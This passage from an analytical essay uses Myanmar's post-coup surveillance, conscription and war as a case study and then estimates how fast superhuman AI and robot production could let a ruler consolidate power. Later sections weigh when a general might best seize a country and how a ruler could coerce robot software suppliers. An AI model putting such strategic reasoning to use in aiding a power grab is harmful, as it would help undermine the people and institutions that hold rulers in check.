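The junta's Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS) still misses some opponents. A teacher who had joined the Civil Disobedience Movement paid a broker 70,000 kyat, about $16, to look up his record and learned that it didn't mention the movement. Others pay for their release after police or soldiers stop them, as a teacher in Mon State did when soldiers at a checkpoint searched her phone, according to Burma News International's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*. If a regime automates the search for suspects but relies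 on badly paid soldiers to arrest them, some suspects will bribe their way free.

### Conscription and elections

The military had activated a conscription law in February 2024, a month before it introduced PSMS. Men aged 18 to 35 and women aged 18 to 27 owe two years of service, which the government can extend to five in an emergency. The Danish Immigration Service's *Myanmar* (2025) cites estimates of 70,000 to 75,000 conscripts by autumn 2025. They receive brief, harsh training before going to the front.

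Recruiters carry out much of Myanmar's conscription without advanced technology. Ward and village leaders keep lists of each household's members and their ages, and soldiers have seized young men at bus stops. A reliable population register would make it easier to find people who avoid service, but the 2024 census counted 32 million people and missed about 20 million.

The generals then held elections in three phases between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, but could not hold them in many areas outside their control. They had already dissolved Suu Kyi's party and at least 39 others. The military's party won 232 of the 263 contested seats in the lower house, according to International IDEA, an organisation that studies democracy. Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup, became president in April.

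To take the presidency, Min Aung Hlaing had to give up command of the armed forces, and he filled the most important military posts with loyal officers. This is an example of the guardianship dilemma, because the new commander has the troops that Min Aung Hlaing used to seize power. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, which publishes the *Myanmar Conflict Map*, doubts that Min Aung Hlaing will find it easy to control both the government and the army.

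### Who controls the country

Estimates of who controls Myanmar's territory differ partly because they measure different things. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Civil War in Myanmar* reports that a 2024 BBC investigation found the military controlled 21 per cent of the country and its opponents 42 per cent. Neither side had firm control of the remaining 37 per cent.

The think tank ISP-Myanmar instead measures the land that the military has lost. Its *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026) puts this at about 38 per cent at the end of 2025, and its *Resistance Forces' Control Areas Expanded After Operation 1027* (2026) puts it at 39.34 per cent by 27 May 2026. The other 61 per cent presumably includes a lot of contested land, so these figures don't contradict the BBC's.

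Towns are easier to count, but the counts still differ. The table compares ISP-Myanmar's later count, from its *MAF's Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026), with those of BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor and the conflict-data organisation ACLED, from ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026).

| Source | Date in 2026 | Towns the military lost | Towns it retook |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor | 15 May | 104 | 17 |
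| ISP-Myanmar | 30 July | 101 | 22 |
| ACLED | July | Not given | About 27 |

By ISP-Myanmar's count, the military had retaken more than a fifth of the towns it lost but only 8.86 per cent of the land. Soldiers can hold a town and the road to it without controlling the surrounding villages. ACLED found that the military had not fully restored its administration even in the places it retook.

In December 2026 the military's main targets were the Arakan Army in the western state of Rakhine, the Kachin Independence Army in the north and the Karen National Union near Thailand, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance* (2026). The United Nations estimates that at least 100,000 people have died since the coup.

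The offensive's results were mixed. On 4 December, Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reported that the military had made little progress in Rakhine after three months. In late November, Kachin forces took an outpost in northern Shan State and cut a military supply route from Mandalay, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026).

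### How far the generals have consolidated power

Min Aung Hlaing has been much more successful at holding off insiders than at controlling the public. No rival general has overthrown him, and he has already stayed in power longer than the median autocrat, who lasts three and a half years. But the regime does not govern much of the country, and much of the population does not comply with it. He plans a peace conference for February 2028 and wants to end the fighting within his five-year term. Even if he succeeds, consolidation could take until 2031, ten years after the coup.

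Surveillance has therefore not been enough for the junta to consolidate power quickly. But Myanmar would be hard for any new ruler to control. The state was weak, with much of its population data on paper, and some of its opponents already had armies, including the Karen National Union, which first took up arms in 1949. In neighbouring Thailand, the general who led the 2014 coup remained prime minister for nine years without a comparable civil war or an AI surveillance system on this scale.

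Older insurgencies explain only part of the delay, because the coup also made new enemies for the regime. The central plains had long supplied many of the army's recruits, but people there rebelled after the coup, and Sagaing and Magway were the country's most violent regions between April and October 2026.

The Myanmar regime's AI was also limited. Its use of tablets to look up identity cards provides little evidence about a regime with expert-level AI, and none about one with capable robots. Myanmar is better evidence about what happens when a regime improves its surveillance but still needs people to make arrests, fight and govern.

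### Foreign help and sanctions

China has helped the military mainly by pressuring its enemies. It brokered truces between the military and two powerful ethnic armies, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army and the Ta'ang National Liberation Army. The military regained some towns through Chinese mediation, three in all, including Lashio. The truces probably mattered more than the towns because they freed battalions to fight elsewhere.

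China and Russia have also been the military's largest arms suppliers. Tom Andrews, then the UN special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported in 2023 that the military had imported at least $1 billion of weapons and related goods since the coup, including $406 million from Russia and $267 million from China. Chinese companies supplied cameras and the internet firewall. Accounts differ on whether PSMS uses Russian technology, Chinese technology or both.

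Western sanctions have made these purchases harder but haven't stopped them. In 2024 Andrews reported that the military's arms purchases through the banking system had fallen by a third in a year, from $377 million to $253 million. Exports by companies in Singapore fell from over $110 million to about $10 million after Singapore's government investigated them. But exports from Thailand doubled to nearly $130 million, which made up for much of the loss.

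Sanctions on jet fuel may have made each flight more expensive, but they haven't grounded Myanmar's air force, which relies on imported fuel. Britain and Canada acted against the jet fuel trade in early 2023, and in August the United States authorised sanctions on anyone operating in Myanmar's jet fuel sector. Amnesty International found in 2024 that fuel was still arriving through Vietnam, after traders had bought and sold it several times. By 6 May 2026, BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor had recorded 3,163 air strikes.

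Foreign investment in Myanmar also fell, from $28.7 billion in 2016–2020 to $7.4 billion in 2021–2025, according to ISP-Myanmar figures in Burma News International's *Five Years Post-Coup, Myanmar Sees No Progress Under Min Aung Hlaing*. It's hard to know how much of this fall to attribute to sanctions, because investors had other reasons to stay away, including the war and constant power cuts.

### Surveillance or conventional force

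The resistance was clearly weaker by the middle of 2026. AFP reported in July that PDF fighters were in retreat and short of weapons, ammunition and expertise, after the truces took away two of their strongest allies. One commander said his side had lost "in politics", mainly because of Chinese pressure.

Conventional force and diplomacy explain the military's gains better than surveillance does. By ISP-Myanmar's count, the military retook 19 of the 22 towns by direct attack and the other three through diplomacy involving China. BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor attributes most of the resistance's losses to air strikes, ground offensives and shortages of fighters and ammunition. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, says increased conscription made the military's 2025 counteroffensives possible.

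The pattern of bombing fits this explanation. The 15 townships that the military later retook suffered 639 of the recorded air strikes, or about 43 each, while the other 162 bombed townships averaged 16. This doesn't prove that the military retook the towns because it bombed them, since it bombs places it is trying to capture. But it is hard to see how it could have retaken them with PSMS, because police can only check identity cards where they already have a checkpoint, and the resistance controlled these towns.

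Some of the military's methods are also simple. In central Myanmar it often attacks from motorised paragliders. When it bombed a school in Magway in November 2026, it said it was acting on a civilian informer's tip and had hit a rebel gathering. Opposition groups said the strike killed at least 20 civilians.

Surveillance may still have helped the junta behind the front. It makes travel riskier for activists and desertion riskier for soldiers, and Su Mon Thazin Aung argues that even an incomplete system frightens people into restraining themselves. Yangon, the most populous region, ranked only 16th out of 18 for recorded political violence in the first seven months of 2026, according to ACLED. But checkpoints and patrols could have kept Yangon fairly quiet without tablets, so its low ranking is weak evidence that PSMS helped.

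Surveillance may even be shrinking the army's pool of recruits. ACLED lists surveillance and arrests for conscription among the reasons young people are leaving the country, and finds that emigration is limiting the military's ability to fight.

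## Whether superhuman AI would remove the frictions

Myanmar's generals have had to consolidate power with tablets, paper records and informers. Superhuman AI would be a far better tool, but how much time it saved would depend on what causes each delay. Some delays occur because nobody has worked out how to do something, some because the ruler is short of physical goods such as robots or chips, and some because other people choose not to cooperate.

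| Friction | Main cause | How superhuman AI could help | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few robots | Missing goods | Design simpler robots and plan factories | Building the factories |
| Records that don't match | Missing thought | Match entries and rewrite old software | Collecting facts nobody recorded |
| False alarms | Missing thought and data | Investigate every alert thoroughly | Waiting for careful plotters to reveal themselves |
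| Disloyal officers | Other people's choices | Expose or persuade them | Seeing whether units obey the replacements |
| Strikes | Other people's choices | Guide untrained replacements | Building machines that can do the work |
| Foreign cut-offs | Other people's choices, then missing goods | Find substitutes and smuggling routes | Building an industry at home |
| Hidden discontent | Other people's choices | Estimate how many people are pretending | Giving people a reason to support the ruler |

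Many of these frictions have more than one cause. Iran's oil workers chose to strike, and the strike hurt the Shah because he had too few other people who could run the oilfields. An AI adviser might have needed only days to find an offer that split the strikers, but building machines to replace them would have taken much longer.

Thinking is the easiest part of consolidating power for AI to supply. The FBI waited eleven years for case software that worked. Superhuman AI could presumably write something better in days, but getting thousands of agents to use it properly would take longer.

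### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Amodei thinks powerful AI could defeat most diseases within five to ten years, yet he also expects other things to hold it back. In 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, compared intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are no use without planes. He listed five limits:

- the speed of the outside world, because cells, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another;
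- missing data;
- complexity, because nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments;
- physical laws.

Physical laws would rarely hinder a new ruler, but the other four factors would. A general has to wait to see how a regiment responds to an order, and no amount of thinking can uncover a plot that two colonels haven't yet discussed.

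Even very good forecasters can fail to predict a complex system, because small errors grow exponentially if the system is chaotic. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements a million times more precise would extend the forecast by only 20 days, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Protests may not behave this way, but in the earlier example of ten people in a square, a slight change in one person's courage decided whether there was a revolt.

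Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. They hold AI back at first, but later people can use AI to get around some of them. Scientists might use it to invent laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments. Similarly, a ruler might replace a regiment with machines instead of continuing to test its loyalty. Amodei also thinks self-improving AI would make less difference than people imagine, because smarter systems would run into the same limits.

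Some online commenters on Amodei's essay found this too cautious. One asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck had no workaround when AI would put far more thought into the problem than civilisation has ever put into any topic. Another expected humanlike robots alone to speed up experiments at least tenfold. These are good reasons to doubt that any particular obstacle is permanent, but a workaround that takes five years to build may come too late to help a new ruler consolidate power.

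### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An intermediate position between the fast and slow ones is that AI removes the cognitive obstacles first and the physical ones some years later. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how this might happen. They expect AI to automate office work first, partly because there is much more data on how people do it than on physical work. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it is trained, whereas factories would need years to produce millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

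| Stage | What happens | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI instructs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones | A single gain of about tenfold in physical output |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots build more robots and more factories | Robots double in about a year at first, or possibly a few years |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines build a wide range of structures | Doubling in days or weeks, at the limit |

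The tenfold gain comes from multiplying three rough guesses. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten.

A ruler could direct enforcers in the same way, with AI telling each police officer which door to knock on and what to look for. This would need no robots, and it could make a small loyal force much more effective. But the estimate is about workers who are willing to follow instructions, and clearer instructions won't persuade an officer who doesn't want to arrest a popular colonel.

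Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the robot factories could reproduce themselves using data on American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. At that rate, the equipment could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because the new robots would also need new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would make design and planning cheaper.

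These figures are very uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. Its main text suggests about a year, but an appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to expect faster growth: robots this profitable would attract outside investors, so manufacturers wouldn't have to wait for earnings from the first robots to fund the next ones.

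Growth should also speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. They base their final limit, a doubling time of days or weeks, on biology, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that very fast reproduction is physically possible, but they give little idea of when engineers could match it. Robots would also have to mine and refine nearly everything they are made of, whereas fruit flies can feed on fruit.

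### Binder's model of an automated economy

Damon Binder, the Coefficient Giving researcher who argued that one unautomated task in twenty would not hold growth back much, estimates these speeds in more detail using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A table might show how much electricity, ore and machining a given amount of aluminium requires. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points.

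Binder uses the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, to estimate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, a more technical account, adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. The mathematician John von Neumann's method then gives the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. Binder estimates that output would double roughly every year.

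An example with invented numbers shows why this is so much faster than today's growth. Suppose a country has machines and buildings worth $100 billion, which produce $120 billion of goods a year after paying for materials and energy. Replacing what wears out costs $20 billion a year. If the country reinvests everything, it has $100 billion left for new machines and buildings, so its stock doubles in a year. If people consume four fifths of the output, only $24 billion is left to reinvest. After replacements, $4 billion remains, which adds 4 per cent to the stock. At that rate, the stock takes about 18 years to double.

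People in the United States consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. They have little reason to build many more factories, because nobody would be available to work in them. Robots would remove this limit. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth theory, similarly finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if machines did no research.

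The model is conservative in some ways. It assumes AI that can do human work but isn't superhuman, and it allows no new technology or production methods. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the growth rate would hardly change, because they are a small share of total output.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* is more optimistic about how intensively factories run and how quickly new ones are built. It estimates growth of 0.68 a year, or a doubling in just over twelve months, if equipment runs at the level firms might reach in a national emergency. That estimate includes construction delays. A simpler version gives a doubling time of about thirteen months, but it allows only six months for buildings, and few builders finish a large factory that fast.

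The tables also describe an economy that makes nearly everything. A ruler in a country without chip plants or machine-tool makers couldn't start this process alone.

### Why total output would still take years to double

A sector that doubles every year soon becomes enormous, but it has to start from something. Today's economy has few autonomous robots, and the machine tools for making more are scarce. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models this with a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, while the ordinary economy adds a fixed share of its output each year. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy does. If the automated sector starts from nothing, this takes:

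years to double = ln(1 + g × v / s) / g

Here g is the automated sector's growth rate, v is the value of the equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output, and s is the share of the old economy's output that goes into the new sector. If the automated sector doubles every year, g is 0.69. If v is 3, the times are as follows.

| Share of output invested in the automated sector (s) | Years until total output doubles |
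|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4 |
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 20% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.4 |

In Binder's fuller model, which has 71 sectors, total output would also take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Yearly robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. That is faster than Epoch's estimates for 2030, because those assume that people run the expansion.

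The last column matters to the dispute about dictators because a government that can ignore consumers could invest a much larger share. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion for similar reasons. In the example, however, raising the share tenfold, from 5 to 50 per cent, saves only three years out of 5.4. Taking half of the country's output would also give people a strong reason to revolt against a new ruler.

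The time it takes to build enough robots is a better guide to how quickly a ruler could become secure than the time it takes to double the whole economy, because prison guards and patrol robots would come from one small part of the economy.

### From 200,000 robots to 20 million

Suppose a country has 200,000 capable robots and wants 20 million, enough to replace much of a big country's manual workforce. That hundredfold increase requires about 6.6 doublings, which would take 6.6 years at one doubling a year, or 3.3 years at one every six months.

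The table also shows a case where growth speeds up, with the doubling time halving after every three doublings. This rate of speedup is near the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

| First doubling time | Growth never speeds up | Doubling time halves after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |

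Even the fastest of these takes more than two years, so a ruler who needed all 20 million robots couldn't consolidate power in months. But on the earlier assumptions, a million robots might be enough to police a country of 100 million people. The existing 200,000 would be enough for a palace guard, and reaching a million would take 2.3 doublings, or 14 months if the number of robots doubles every six months.

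But robots can't build more robots while they are guarding prisons. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every 12. At that pace, 6.6 doublings would take 11 years. A frightened ruler who put every new robot on patrol would be safer this year but have fewer robots later.

### Whether a ruler could ignore the limits

One of Amodei's five limits depends partly on the AI having good values. He says that many things can't be done without breaking laws, harming people or damaging society, and that an AI with good values wouldn't want to do them. A dictator with an obedient AI could do them anyway, which would loosen this limit but leave the other four in place.

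A ruler who no longer needed people's permission would still need their cooperation, so some delay would remain. A Western dictator could abolish planning permits by decree. If permits explained the whole difference between a Western factory that takes two years to build and a Chinese one that takes six to nine months, that would save more than a year on each factory. But some of the difference comes from China's experienced builders and nearby suppliers, which the dictator couldn't create by decree.

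Safety rules are a similar case. A ruler who doesn't care about bystanders could accept drones that sometimes kill them, and so deploy drones earlier than a democracy would. But testing also shows whether a system works. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in real hospitals. A ruler who skipped the trials of a robot guard would discover its faults only after deploying it.

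Kapoor and colleagues use drug testing to explain why they expect human and organisational change to set the pace. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether better methods, such as testing on computer models, could make trials faster. A dictator could force prisoners to take an untested drug, but if the drug takes a year to work, the trial still takes a year.

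Loyalty also takes time to test. A new colonel who obeys every order in the first month might be loyal or might just be waiting for a better moment. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Judging a colonel's loyalty seems closer to an open-ended task. Superhuman AI would by definition have closed most of this gap, so their evidence is mainly a reason to expect superhuman AI to arrive later.

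People sometimes decide quickly, however. Officers deserted the Kapp Putsch within days, and soldiers often accept a coup overnight. Superhuman AI could prepare a separate offer or threat for each of the forty colonels and deliver them all within a minute. If every colonel gave in, this friction would disappear faster than anyone could build a factory. But the colonels might also have AI advisers, who would probably warn them that the ruler's promises will be worthless once the robots arrive.

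A reader's comment on Forethought's podcast helps explain why this is harder than it looks. AI could work out how much wood and labour a chair requires without asking a carpenter, but it would have much more trouble working out what price the carpenter would accept. It would be similarly hard to work out what the colonel would want in return for staying loyal, and the colonel has good reason to lie about it.

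### Seizing power before or after automation

Superhuman AI would therefore save a ruler much more time if the country already had plenty of robots. The table compares three rulers who take power at different moments.

| | Late 2026 | After superhuman AI, but before many robots | After robots and automated offices are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes arrests | People | People, with AI directing and watching them | Mostly robots already in service |
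| Who runs taxes and payroll | Officials with old software | AI, once officials hand over the systems | AI that already runs them |
| Who could stop the country by striking | Many groups | Mainly manual workers | Very few people |
| Which insiders are most dangerous | Commanders | Commanders who can see that robots are coming | Whoever controls the robots' software |
| What foreigners could cut off | Cloud services, chips and parts | Chips, parts and imported robots | Mainly parts and software updates |

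If a country had spent years automating before the seizure, its new ruler would face few of the frictions that have slowed other rulers. Consolidation is counted from the seizure, so it would not include those years.

Suppose one general seizes a country in 2028 but isn't secure until 2034, when robots replace the last unreliable regiments. Another waits until 2034 to seize power, takes control of the same kind of robots and is secure within a few months. Both become secure in the same year with the same technology, but the first has spent six years consolidating power. Predictions of fast and slow consolidation could therefore both be right for seizures at different times.

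A general might therefore prefer to wait until the robots were ready before seizing power. Assuming the median autocrat's 18 per cent risk of losing power each year, a ruler who took over one year before the robots were ready would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting until they were. A ruler who took over three years before would have a 55 per cent chance. But waiting is also risky, because a rival might act sooner, a president's term might end, or the legislature might use the extra years to decide who can give the robots orders.

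A late seizure would face friction too. If one company supplied the software for most of the country's robots, a ruler might take them over by forcing a single update. But if fifty companies did, the ruler would have to coerce all fifty before any of them warned the others or switched its robots off. Many of the robots might also follow instructions to obey the law. The delay would then depend more on how many people could refuse to hand over the robots than on how many robots the country had.

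### How close the cognitive stage may be

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects superhuman AI fairly soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. A superhuman AI researcher here means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. AI at that level would be superhuman, but this forecast doesn't include robots.

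Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone raises the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the historical one. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of that speedup by November.

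Lifland and colleagues then compared several ways of projecting the trend, which gave dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The methods agree fairly closely, but they aren't independent, because several rely on the same estimate of Anthropic's speed. The team also published quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors. It couldn't reach strong conclusions about why its previous model had been wrong.

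The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved much earlier in a short time. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved the date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. These changes suggest that the group had been underestimating the pace of AI progress, but a forecast that moves by more than a year in a few months could also move back.

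Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, gives a similar date in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He expects powerful AI if the long-running trend between computing power and capability continues for "only a year or two longer". But Binder says that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

If superhuman AI arrived at the end of 2027 and the ordinary economy then invested 5 to 20 per cent of its output in automation, total output in the earlier example would take until some time between mid-2031 and mid-2033 to double. Anyone who seized power in the first few years after the AI arrived would have extraordinary advice but too few robots to act on all of it. If superhuman AI arrived later, this shortage would probably be shorter, because manufacturers are already increasing robot production every year and would have more robots ready.
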